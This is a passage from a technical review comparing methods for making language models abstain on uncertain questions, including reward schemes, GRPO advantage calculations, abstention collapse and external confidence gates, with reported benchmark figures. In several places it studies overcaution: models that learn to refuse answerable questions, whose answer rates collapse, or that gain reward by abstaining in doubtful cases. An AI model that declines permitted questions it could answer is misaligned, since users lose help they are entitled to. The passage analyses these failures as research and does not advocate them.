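On TriviaQA, most of the improvement over the prompt came from finetuning itself, and cleaning the data added about 3 points. On Natural Questions, R-Tuning was no better than the prompt. An and colleagues also achieved part of GeoDe's gain with a simpler filter. When they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in all ten attempts or incorrectly in all ten, Qwen3-8B scored 76.2 on TriviaQA.

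GeoDe is meant to reduce both needless refusals and wrong answers. On TriviaQA, its F1 score for answering known questions was higher than R-Tuning's, at 80.9 versus 77.3 for Llama and 77.7 versus 75.8 for Qwen. But when the prompt included retrieved passages that contained the correct answer, the better of GeoDe's two variants lost two right answers for each wrong one it avoided. It gave 55.8% right answers and 9.2% wrong ones, compared with 61.0% and 11.8% for R-Tuning.

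The mix of training examples also affects how often the model answers. With the total fixed at 20,000 examples, a larger share of known questions increased both right and wrong answers. The mix therefore acts somewhat like a gate's threshold, except that the developer must choose it before training. An and colleagues conclude that finetuning for abstention cannot eliminate both needless refusals and wrong answers.

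R-Tuning's labels mark what the model doesn't know, but a model should also abstain when a question has a false premise or lacks necessary information. Many questions in AbstentionBench are of these kinds. R-Tuning partly carries over to them. On FalseQA, whose questions contradict common sense, Llama abstained on 49.8% with the prompt and 91.8% after R-Tuning. Qwen's rate rose less, from 62.4% to 67.5%. On questions about invented entities, R-Tuning lowered Qwen's abstention rate from 85.9% to 78.2%, while GeoDe raised it to 94.5%. Like the robot benchmark, these tests don't measure needless refusals.

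### Rewards for right, wrong and withheld answers

*TruthRL* (2025) uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. GRPO samples a group of replies and subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward. The difference, called the advantage, determines whether the update makes that reply more or less probable.

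Suppose a group contains one right answer, two wrong answers and one "I don't know". The average reward is −0.25, so the abstention has an advantage of 0.25 and becomes more probable. If one of the wrong answers had been right, the average would be +0.25 and the abstention would become less probable. The update favours abstaining when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, which matches the 0.5 threshold these rewards imply.

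Models trained with this three-way reward behaved differently from models trained with a binary reward, which scores abstentions and errors the same. Their abstention rate rose steadily during training on one group of questions and fell on another, so the reward didn't just make them abstain more on every question.

Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL on three models and tested each on three sets of factual questions. On average, the starting models had got 84% of the questions that the trained models declined wrong. In all nine combinations of model and question set, training also changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, for an average net gain of about 5 correct answers per 100 questions answered. Some of TruthRL's benefit therefore comes from learning to answer better, and an experiment has to separate this from the benefit of learning to abstain.

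### When the penalty cancels out

A larger penalty for errors should make a model more cautious, but subtracting the group average can remove the penalty's effect. The scoring rule of Terven and colleagues can also be written as

$$R_\tau = c - \tau a,$$

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and *a* is 1 for any answer and 0 for an abstention. Every answer, right or wrong, therefore costs τ. If all the sampled replies are answers, they all pay the same cost, so it cancels when the average is subtracted.

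Here are two groups of four replies, with the advantage computed at a low and a high threshold:

| Group and reply | Reward at τ = 0.6 | Advantage | Reward at τ = 0.9 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Four answers:** the right one | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Each of the three wrong ones | −0.6 | −0.25 | −0.9 | −0.25 |
| **Three answers and an abstention:** the right answer | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
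| Each of the two wrong answers | −0.6 | −0.40 | −0.9 | −0.475 |
| The abstention | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.425 |

In the group of four answers, raising the threshold changes every reward but none of the advantages. If one reply is an abstention instead, the higher threshold more than doubles that reply's advantage. Comparing each reply only with the others in its group, as Terven and colleagues do, multiplies every advantage by 4/3, but the effect of the threshold still cancels out when all four replies are answers.

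The version that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −*L* for a wrong one behaves almost the same way. In a group with one right and three wrong answers, the advantage is 0.75(1 + *L*) for the right answer and −0.25(1 + *L*) for each wrong one, so a larger penalty only scales up the update. GRPO normally divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes that effect.

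If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, however large the penalty. Training on this group therefore doesn't make the model more likely to abstain, even if it is confidently wrong about the question. A developer who wants the model to learn from the penalty for errors has to ensure that some of the sampled replies are abstentions.

### Why answer rates collapse

Training can also make a model abstain too readily. Zhang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for abstention tends to produce answer rates in a narrow, conservative range, even when developers use different incentives. When they retrained TruthRL with other rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered barely changed. A model trained this way can still answer most questions, and Qwen2.5-7B trained with the default reward answered 72.7% of those in TriviaQA. But developers who want a different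 answer rate may not be able to get it by changing the reward alone.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) traces the collapse to the way training steers the model. Training normally relies on a reward and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but both can lose their effect. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are.

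A simplified case with one question and two actions shows how. Let *q* be the probability of abstaining, *q*₀ the same probability in the starting model, *v* the average reward for answering and β the weight of the drift penalty. If abstaining earns 0, the push on the log-odds of abstaining is

$$q(1-q)\left[-v - \beta\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\right)\right].$$

The factor *q*(1 − *q*) multiplies both the reward and the penalty. It is 0.25 when *q* is 0.5 but about 0.001 when *q* is 0.999. The bracket grows as *q* approaches 1, but much more slowly than the factor shrinks, so even if answering would now earn a positive reward, training barely moves the model back towards it. At *q* = 0.999, fewer than 1% of groups of eight replies would contain any answer.

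*UCPO* (2026) tries to improve the signal by separating abstentions from answers. It argues that when a group has many right answers, subtracting the average reward gives an abstention a negative advantage and so penalises honest expressions of uncertainty. UCPO instead derives a separate advantage for uncertain replies from the advantage of the right answers. It also discards groups whose definite answers were all right or all wrong.

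Both changes have a drawback. If most of a model's answers to a question are right and wrong answers lose 1 point, answering is the better choice, so a negative advantage for abstaining can be correct. The discarded groups include those in which every answer was wrong, where abstaining would help most. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that adjusting the advantages can fully prevent collapse if it happens because both the reward and the drift penalty lose their effect.

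The same factor is small when *q* is close to 0, so a model that rarely abstains at first may learn slowly too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Mem-π*, where they trained a memory model to give hints to an agent, a separate language model that carries out tasks such as navigating websites. The memory model abstains by giving no hint and letting the agent try the task alone.

The memory model's vocabulary included two added markers, one for giving a hint and one for withholding it. When both markers were about equally likely at the start, the abstention rate settled at 34% on WebArena, a set of website tasks, within roughly 100 training steps. When the marker for withholding started with a probability near zero, abstention rose slowly to only about 21%.

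Their method also puts one abstention and three hints in every group of four, so training always compares abstaining with giving a hint, which ordinary sampling might miss. If the agent succeeds alone but only one of the three hints leads to success, abstaining scores 1 and giving a hint averages 1/3 (before a small deduction for length), so the update makes abstaining more likely. Without the forced abstention, the agent's success rate on WebArena was 38.3% instead of 43.1%.

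The trained memory model withheld hints on 71% of the easiest WebArena tasks and 13% of the hardest. This makes sense because the agent needs less help with easy tasks, but a question-answering model should abstain more often on hard questions. Only the training process is therefore relevant to question answering, where balanced starting probabilities and forced abstentions could both help.

### Abstention as a training signal for search

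Learning to abstain can be useful even in a system that always answers once deployed. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) trained one model in two roles: a searcher that collects documents, and a generator that answers from those documents or abstains if they are insufficient. Their method, DAC, is meant to prevent either role from losing reward because of the other's mistakes.

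An automatic check decides whether the documents are sufficient, mainly by looking for the reference answer in them. The rewards then depend on both the documents and the generator's reply:

| | Generator's reward | Searcher's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient documents, correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient documents, wrong answer | 0 | 1 |
| Sufficient documents, abstention | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient documents, abstention | 1 | 0 |
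| Insufficient documents, any answer | 0 | 0 |

Qwen3-8B trained this way matched the reference answer on an average of 47.2% of questions across seven question sets, compared with 45.6% for each of the two best baselines. With Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 42.3% and 40.3%. Park and colleagues switched abstention off for these tests, so the gains came from better searching and answering rather than from declining difficult questions.

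The abstentions did contribute during training. The average for Qwen3-8B fell by 1.6 points when the searcher's reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, and by 2.2 points when it depended only on whether the documents were sufficient.

The generator's rewards can also encourage needless abstention. Let *s* be the probability that the documents are sufficient and *a* the probability that the generator answers correctly when they are. Answering earns *sa* on average, and abstaining earns 1 − *s*, so answering is better only if

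$$s > \frac{1}{1+a}.$$

If *a* is 0.9, answering gets more reward than abstaining only when the documents have more than a 53% chance of being sufficient. If *a* is 0.5, the threshold rises to 67%. A generator that is still poor at using documents therefore gets more reward by abstaining in doubtful cases, but this gives it less practice on the difficult ones.

To counter this, Park and colleagues added irrelevant or weakly related documents to sufficient ones and still rewarded correct answers. This gave the generator practice with difficult but answerable questions. Without these examples, it abstained more often when it should have answered, and average accuracy fell by 2.6 points even with abstention turned off at test time. About 100 further training steps that rewarded only correct answers raised average accuracy by 0.7 points.

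The generator's decisions were also informative. When Park and colleagues forced it to answer where it had abstained, its accuracy was substantially lower. A deployed system could respond to an abstention by searching again or asking the user for help.

### Deciding whether to speak

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an assistant that follows a conversation among several people and must decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking would help if, for example, someone has just stated a wrong fact. The benchmark has about 173,000 decision points from roughly 16,000 synthetic conversations. The assistant should speak at about 13% of these points.

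The main model was Qwen3-8B, which can either reason in text before deciding or output the decision at once. Mendi and Bent compared the original model with several trained versions on 400 decision points:

| Qwen3-8B | Macro F1 | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no reasoning | 0.096 | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Original, with reasoning | 0.536 | 23.2% | 57.9% |
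| Trained on the decision, no reasoning | 0.620 | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| The same trained model, with reasoning | 0.367 | 62.4% | 23.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 0.520 | 32.9% | 39.5% |

Without reasoning, the original model spoke almost every time. Reasoning greatly improved its score without any training, although the score was still modest. The error rates imply that the assistant should have spoken at only 38 of the 400 points, so one that always stayed silent would have a macro F1 of about 0.475.

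Finetuning on the decision alone gave the best result. The trained model intervened at 35 of the 38 points where it should have, compared with 16 for the original model with reasoning. But it also intervened at about 100 points where it should have stayed silent, so roughly three-quarters of its interventions were mistakes.

Larger prompted models still scored lower than trained ones. GPT-5.1 scored 0.436 without reasoning and 0.288 with it. These results favour training over prompting for this task, but Mendi and Bent did not test external gates. They used each model's natural decisions and did not tune a threshold on the original model's scores.

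The improved model produces only a decision, without reasoning that a person could inspect. When Mendi and Bent turned reasoning back on, its score fell below that of the original model. The loss was smaller for the larger Qwen3-30B. After training, it scored 0.713 without reasoning and 0.562 with it, which was still above the original model's 0.494. They tested Qwen3-30B on only 200 decision points.

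They also tried to train the decision while preserving the reasoning. They collected examples in which the model's reasoning had led to the right decision, then trained the model only on the final decision in each. The model still reasoned in about 99% of cases, but it got no better at the difficult ones, because it had already solved every training example.

Macro F1 fell from 0.455 to 0.357 when the share of training examples that called for speaking was raised from 13%, the real proportion, to 50%. Training on the 50% mix raised AUROC only slightly, from 0.637 in the original model to 0.66. It made the model speak more often without making it much better at identifying when it should.

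Reinforcement learning did not help either. It scored 0.520, and a version that also rewarded dependence on the reasoning scored 0.549, both within the variation between training runs. Mendi and Bent attribute the failure to groups in which every reply makes the same decision, so all the advantages are zero. In the original setup, about 15 in 16 groups gave no learning signal.

In a follow-up experiment, more varied sampling and larger groups reduced the proportion of unusable groups to about 3 in 16, but performance levelled off at about the same point. A shortage of usable groups therefore cannot be the whole explanation. It may still contribute, since the remaining unusable groups could include the confidently wrong decisions that most needed correction.

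Changing the payoffs changed the model's decisions. In a single run with an extra penalty for staying silent when the model should have spoken, that error fell to 15.8% of cases, but needless interventions rose to 79.0% and macro F1 dropped to 0.261.

Mendi and Bent then used probes to find when each model's decision forms. The probes predicted what the model would do, whether or not that was the right choice. Before the original model began to reason, the probe's AUROC was 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through three-quarters of the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end. In the model trained on the decision, it was 0.997 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

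The late rise is consistent with a decision that forms during the reasoning, but by then the hidden states also reflect the text the model has just written, which may reveal the decision. In a separate test, Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced part of it with neutral filler of the same length. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to those the model made with its full reasoning, so the content of the reasoning had a modest influence on the decision.

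## Comparisons at the same answer rate

Most training studies so far compare a trained model with the original model given a prompt. The original model with an external gate is a stronger baseline, provided both systems answer the same share of questions. Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison in October 2026 and found that a good gate selected which answers to withhold about as well as a model trained to abstain.

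### One point and a curve

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a system that can decline as a pair of functions, one that makes a prediction and one that decides whether to release it. If the release depends on a score and a threshold, each threshold gives one pair of coverage (the share of questions answered) and risk (the error rate on those answers), and varying the threshold traces a curve. A trained policy has no threshold to vary, so it gives a single point on the same plot. To match the coverage of a trained model that answered 727 of 1,000 questions, the system with a threshold releases its 727 highest-scoring answers.

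### Two sources of lower risk

At a fixed coverage, a system can reduce its risk by producing fewer wrong answers or by withholding more of them. Zhang and colleagues separate these by following each question from the starting model to the final system. Suppose the starting model gets *E*₀ of *N* questions wrong. The final system turns *F* wrong answers into right ones, turns *B* right answers into wrong ones, and withholds *W* questions that the starting model got wrong. The number of errors left is

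$$E = E_0 - (F - B) - W.$$

Dividing by the number of answered questions, *cN* at coverage *c*, gives the risk:

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - \underbrace{\frac{F-B}{cN}}_{G_{\text{ans}}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{W}{(1-c)N}}_{G_{\text{dis}}},$$

where *r*₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. *G*<sub>ans</sub>, the answering ability, is the net number of corrected answers per question answered. *G*<sub>dis</sub>, the distinguishing ability, is the share of withheld questions that the starting model had got wrong. Two systems built from the same model and compared at the same coverage share *r*₀ and *c*, so any difference in risk has to come from these two terms.

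Suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. An inference-time gate withholds 30 answers, 24 of them (80%) wrong, which leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, an error rate of 22.9%. A trained policy withholds the same number of right and wrong answers, but also corrects a net five of the remaining ones. That leaves 11 errors in 70 answers, an error rate of 15.7%. The 7.1-point difference (5/70) comes entirely from the corrected answers.

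The equation is exact, but the names of its terms are a little misleading. The distinguishing term is calculated from the starting model's mistakes, even though training has changed the answers. Suppose training enables the model to correct ten of the 40 wrong answers. If the policy withholds 24 of the other 30, it keeps all ten corrections and leaves 6 errors. If the 24 it withholds include those ten, it leaves 16 errors. Distinguishing ability is 80% in both cases, so the difference is counted as better answering, although it comes entirely from choosing better what to withhold. A cleaner test needs a gate on a model that has also learned to answer better, and Zhang and colleagues built such a gate.

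### TruthRL against gates on the starting model

They began with TruthRL, using its default reward of zero for an abstention. The starting models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. The questions came from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, and the models had to answer from memory after reasoning in writing. They trained each model separately on each question set, for a total of nine training runs.

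The gates used three scores. The simplest is the average log-probability of the tokens in the final answer, and another is P(True). The third, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues drew ten extra answers per question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. With *p*ₖ as the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

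$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

and the gate releases the answers with the lowest entropy. If a model gives someone's birthplace as "Paris" four times, "Paris, France" three times, "Lyon" twice and "Nice" once, there are three groups and the entropy is 0.80. Counting each wording separately would give 1.28 and overstate the model's uncertainty. Ten answers with the same meaning give zero.

Like other entropy-based gates, this one can release a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. Sebastian Farquhar, who helped develop the method, acknowledged this in a University of Oxford announcement (2024). OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a post by the Oxford research group behind the method, notes that "hallucination" now covers almost every kind of error and that there is no reason to expect a single mechanism. Semantic entropy did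 poorly in the study of the commit-abstain circuit, but the task there was to spot unanswerable questions rather than wrong answers to answerable ones, as it was here.

| Average over nine settings | Distinguishing ability | Answering ability |
|---|---|---|
| Gate on raw log-probability | 59.47% | 0 |
| Gate on P(True) | 74.84% | 0 |
| Gate on semantic entropy | 84.64% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.29% | 5.07% |

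A gate on the starting model does not change the model's answers, so the gate's answering ability is zero by construction. Semantic entropy had higher distinguishing ability than TruthRL in six of the nine settings, and the two never differed by more than 1.4 points. TruthRL still had the lower average risk, 26.9% against 31.3%. By this accounting, its risk was lower because its answers were better.

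The choice of gate clearly matters. The published risks imply that withholding answers at random would give an average distinguishing ability of about 55%, because the starting models got many of these questions wrong. Raw log-probability did barely better. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) offers a likely reason: once a model has reasoned its way to an answer, the probability of the final tokens depends heavily on the preceding reasoning. If TruthRL had been compared only with the log-probability gate, training would have appeared to greatly improve the choice of when to abstain.

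Zhang and colleagues counted only questions on which every method produced a valid reply. Most of the invalid replies came from the starting models, so this rule favours the gates on those models.

### Training for accuracy, then selecting

Zhang and colleagues propose TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select), which first trains the model with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. This reward gives the model no reason to abstain. A gate then selects which of the improved answers to release. For the gate, they tried both semantic entropy and a probe, fitted separately to each trained model, on the hidden state at the end of the reply.

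The comparison covered R-Tuning, UCPO and three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining. All the methods started from the same models and used the same training questions.

| Average risk at the trained policy's coverage | Trained policy | Starting model, semantic entropy | Starting model, probe | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
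| TruthRL, mean of three versions | 27.4% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 27.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

TAPS with the probe had an average risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL, 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning and 9.4 points lower than UCPO. R-Tuning and UCPO also did worse than gates on the starting model, which had no accuracy training, while TruthRL did better than those gates.

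The average margin over TruthRL comes from one model, Qwen3-8B. TAPS with the probe had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, including all nine on Qwen3-8B, where it led by an average of 5.05 points. On the other two models it won 8 of 18, with four of those wins by less than 0.4 points, and its average risk was 0.30 points higher than TruthRL's. The 27 comparisons are not independent, because each TAPS model is compared with three versions of TruthRL that have similar answer rates. The results suggest a tie on the two ordinary chat models and a clear win for TAPS on Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model.

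The semantic entropy version is more informative for the dispute about training because no part of it was trained to decide when to abstain. It scored 0.17 points higher than TruthRL on average, which is effectively a tie. The strong claim therefore fails under both of its readings for answering or abstaining on short factual questions. The semantic entropy version requires ten extra answers per question, while the probe takes almost no compute to run but needs labelled answers.

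Most of the improvement in TAPS came from accuracy training. It raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points and, in 81 of 90 matched comparisons, lowered risk relative to the starting model with the same gate. But it could also damage the signals a gate relies on. For Llama, the log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy scores often became much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, while the refitted probe kept its ability to do so. A developer who improves a model's answers but keeps the old gate may therefore lose part of the gain.

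Zhang and colleagues also put a probe on top of TruthRL for Qwen3-8B. On TriviaQA, the combination matched TAPS over the range of coverage they shared. On the other two question sets, it sometimes did better than TAPS at low coverage and did worse near TruthRL's own answer rate. Adding a probe can only lower coverage, because it can't recover answers to questions TruthRL declined. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested each system on the same question set, which favours a probe because probes can do poorly on other data. For example, the selector that Terven and colleagues trained on TriviaQA scored lower on another dataset than always abstaining would have.

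### A contrary result from Reinforced Hesitation

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reached a conclusion more favourable to training. Its method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*L* for a wrong answer. It trains a separate model, called a specialist, for each penalty *L*.

Mohamadi and colleagues turned to training after testing 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with penalties stated in the prompt. None of the models abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions, even at a penalty of 100. They conclude that prompts cannot override what training has instilled, but GPT-4o's abstention rate on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA rose from 4.9% without a penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100.

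The comparison with an external gate used Qwen3.5-4B on 2,538 difficult problems from the MATH benchmark, with 16 attempts at each. Utility is the number of right answers minus *L* times the number of wrong ones, per 100 problems. The gate used the confidence stated by a model trained with RLCR, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards right answers and stated confidence close to the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The gate released an answer if that confidence reached *L*/(1 + *L*), the threshold from decision theory.

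| Penalty *L* | Threshold | RLCR gate: coverage / risk | Specialist: coverage / risk | Specialist's lead in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% / 11.3% | 99.9% / 11.4% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 94.7% / 7.8% | 93.9% / 6.7% | +1.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 86.8% / 6.7% | 91.8% / 6.6% | +4.4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 86.7% / 6.7% | 87.0% / 6.0% | +4.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 45.3% / 5.7% | 65.6% / 4.2% | +18.6 |

Mohamadi and colleagues point out that the two approaches should agree in the ideal case. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the calibration part of RLCR's reward for stating a confidence *q* is proportional on average to 2*pq* − *q*², which is highest at *q* = *p*. A perfectly trained RLCR model would thus state its true chance of being right, and applying the threshold to it would give the best decision. The specialists' lead must therefore come from imperfect training. Mohamadi and colleagues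 attribute it to the specialist having to learn only a decision, while RLCR has to learn an accurate probability for every answer.

The gate's coverage barely changed when the threshold rose from 0.67 to 0.83, but fell by 41 points when it rose to 0.91. About 41 of every 100 answers must therefore have had a stated confidence between 0.83 and 0.91. The problem may be that models tend to state round numbers, and an answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 just misses the threshold of 10/11, or 0.909.

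Moving the threshold would have improved the gate's score. At a penalty of 10, the gate scored about 17 points. The threshold of 0.83 would have raised that to about 23 and cut the specialist's lead from 18.6 points to about 12. At a penalty of 2, the threshold of 0.50 would have cut the lead from 4.4 points to about 1. A developer could find these thresholds using a set of labelled problems, just as recalibration corrects P(True).

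The specialist still leads when the answer rates are similar. At a penalty of 10, withholding a random half of the gate's answers with confidence between 0.83 and 0.91 would bring its coverage close to the specialist's. The gate would then give about 4.2 wrong answers per 100 problems, compared with the specialist's 2.8. At a penalty of 5, where the two systems answered nearly the same share of problems, the specialist's risk was about 0.7 points lower, which the penalty magnified into a lead of 4 points. Some of the remaining lead may come from checkpoint selection. Mohamadi and colleagues kept the checkpoint for each specialist that scored best at its own penalty on the same problems used for these results, but they used a single RLCR checkpoint for all five penalties.

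### Why the two studies differ

The gates vary widely in quality. Zhang and colleagues found that semantic entropy and probes ranked answers well. RLCR's stated confidence is a weaker signal when errors have to be rare. Rodriguez and Rohrbach measured the share of questions a gate could answer while keeping its risk at or below 5%. On three sets of mathematics problems, the share was 0.8% for RLCR, 33.6% for a separately trained classifier, and 42.4% for their own method, which rewards a model for ranking its confidence correctly across questions. All three systems got 73 to 74% of the problems right, so the gap came from the confidence scores. Nobody has compared Reinforced Hesitation with one of these stronger gates.

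Better answering explains TruthRL's lead but cannot explain the specialists' lead in the same way. RLCR also trains the model to answer correctly, and at a penalty of zero it solved 88.7% of the problems, compared with 88.5% for the specialist. The RLCR gate is therefore more like TAPS with a poor score than like a gate on an untrained model.

The two studies also covered different ranges of penalties for wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues gave TruthRL abstention rewards from −0.5 to 0.5, which correspond to penalties between a third and 3. Within that range, Mohamadi and colleagues also found modest leads, which mostly shrink further with a better threshold. Their large lead appeared at a penalty of 10, and Zhang and colleagues tested no comparable penalty.

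The kind of question may also matter. Once a model has recalled an answer to a short factual question, it has little left to decide. In a long mathematics problem, it can also decide whether further work is worth the risk. Mohamadi and colleagues argue that training for a penalty affects this decision as well as the final decision whether to answer. They did not isolate the effect, so it is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the specialists' remaining lead.

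The specialists abstained on suitable problems, given their penalties. The specialist for a penalty of 1 usually declined 154 problems, and the model trained without a penalty was right on only 33.6% of those, compared with 88.5% overall. The specialist for a penalty of 10 usually declined 878 problems, and the unpenalised model was right on 75.2% of those. About three in four of these abstentions probably gave up a correct answer, but they were consistent with a rule that requires 91% confidence to answer.

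### The cost of a separate model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues obtained a wide range of answer rates by training a separate model for each penalty. On MATH, abstention rose from almost zero to 34% as the penalty increased. On medical questions, specialists built from Qwen3-1.7B answered 54%, 21% and 7% of questions at penalties of 1, 2 and 5, and their accuracy on the questions they answered rose from 59% to 87%. At a penalty of 10, however, the medical specialist declined nearly every question, and on logic puzzles the model trained with a penalty of 20 always abstained. TruthRL's answer rate, by contrast, barely changed with its reward.

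A single model given the penalty in its prompt would be more practical. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one on MATH, drawing the penalty for each example at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 for the specialists. A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better.

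The training objective helps to explain this. If the model ignores the stated penalty, its rates of right and wrong answers are the same at every *L*, and its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_L\big[P(\text{right}) - L\,P(\text{wrong})\big] = P(\text{right}) - \bar{L}\,P(\text{wrong}),$$

with *L̄* = 3.6. A model can therefore do fairly well by learning one level of caution for the average penalty, and the training run stayed close to that solution.

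Mohamadi and colleagues recover some flexibility by running the specialists in order, from the most cautious to the least, and stopping at the first answer. The specialist for a penalty of 10 alone answers 65.6% of the MATH problems. Adding the specialist for a penalty of 5 raises coverage to 88.0% with a risk of 6.1%, and adding the other three raises it to 99.9% with a risk of 10.0%. The full sequence uses an average of 1.58 model calls per problem. This approach gives an operator five settings but requires five training runs, whereas an external gate with a fine-grained score offers nearly any answer rate from one model.

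## Tests on thresholds and datasets not used in training

Zhang and colleagues trained, calibrated and tested each system on questions from the same dataset. Conditions in deployment rarely match training this closely. Users may lose more from a wrong answer than developers assumed during training, and they may ask about subjects not covered in the training questions.

A model trained for one error penalty can score badly under another, even when nothing else changes. Mohamadi and colleagues trained logic-puzzle models for specific penalties, then tested each model at other penalties. The model trained without a penalty earned 0.84 points per puzzle when errors were not penalized, but lost 2.36 points per puzzle when the penalty was 20 points per error. The model trained with a penalty of 10 still earned 0.56 points per puzzle at a penalty of 20.

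An external gate handles a new threshold by comparing the score with a different number, whereas a trained policy must have learned what the number in the prompt means. New questions are harder than new thresholds for both methods. The system may become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it may still rank them well but lose its calibration, so a gate puts the cutoff at the wrong point in the ranking.

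### Four trained policies and a learned selector

Terven and colleagues used Qwen3-14B to test both training the decision and imposing it at inference time. They used reinforcement learning to train four versions of an answering policy on 504 TriviaQA questions. Each version was given every question three times, with a threshold of 0.60, 0.75 or 0.90 in the prompt, and generated eight replies each time.

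| Policy | Replies compared with one another | Thresholds seen with each question | Threshold used in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four | One | The stated one |
| B | Eight | One | The stated one |
| C | Eight | All three | The stated one |
| D | Eight | All three | Always 0.75 |

The external gates on the original model were a filter on P(True) and the learned selector described earlier, which was trained on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. Terven and colleagues recalibrated both gates on the same 500 additional questions. They trained the selector and each policy three times with different random seeds.

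The test used 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions drawn from Natural Questions. The thresholds were 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which was used to train any policy. The table averages utility and coverage over the two thresholds and, for trained systems, over the three seeds. Risk is calculated from all the released answers pooled together.

| | TriviaQA: utility | Coverage | Risk | NQ-Open: utility | Coverage | Risk |
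|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | −0.1412 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.2786 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Policy A | −0.0094 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.0381 | 12.8% | 55.6% |
| Policy B | −0.0012 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.0356 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Policy C | +0.0091 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.0225 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Policy D | −0.0267 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.0769 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
| Raw P(True) filter | −0.0752 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.2294 | 50.7% | 70.4% |
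| Recalibrated P(True) filter | +0.0242 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.0308 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Filter refitted on the selector's labels | +0.0241 | 20.1% | 23.0% | −0.0308 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | +0.0425 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.0120 | 9.5% | 43.0% |

The utilities are small partly because a correct answer earns only 0.35 points at the lower threshold and 0.15 at the higher one. On TriviaQA, the selector beat the recalibrated filter by 0.0183 (99% interval 0.0104 to 0.0259) and scored higher with every seed.

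At a threshold of 0.65, the filter released answers to 40.2% of the questions with a risk of 23.0%, and the selector released about 41% with a risk of 16.2%. Coverage was almost equal, so the selector was better at choosing which answers to release. At 0.85, the filter released only two of its 2,000 answers, because almost none had a recalibrated probability that high. The selector released 20.9%, with a risk of 11.3%. The higher threshold therefore accounts for nearly all of the increase in average coverage.

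The selector improved the ranking itself, raising the AUROC from 0.779 to 0.852. Its extra labels do not explain why it did better, because the control that refitted P(True) on the same labels performed almost identically to the original filter.

### How the trained policies responded to the threshold

All four policies scored far better than the original model with the threshold in its prompt. They answered less than 60% as many questions and had lower risk. But the differences among the four were inconclusive. Policy C scored 0.036 higher than D on average, which would support tying the reward to the stated threshold, but it scored lower with one of the three seeds, and the 99% interval for the difference ran from −0.022 to 0.084. The intervals for A versus B and B versus C also included zero.

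The policies barely responded to the threshold. When it rose from 0.65 to 0.85, C's coverage fell by 2.0 percentage points. D's fell by 2.2, although its reward ignored the stated threshold. On 200 TriviaQA questions that every system answered at six thresholds, the contrast with the gates is plain:

| Coverage at a threshold of | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
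| Policy C | 29.8% | 30.8% | 30.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% | 24.5% |
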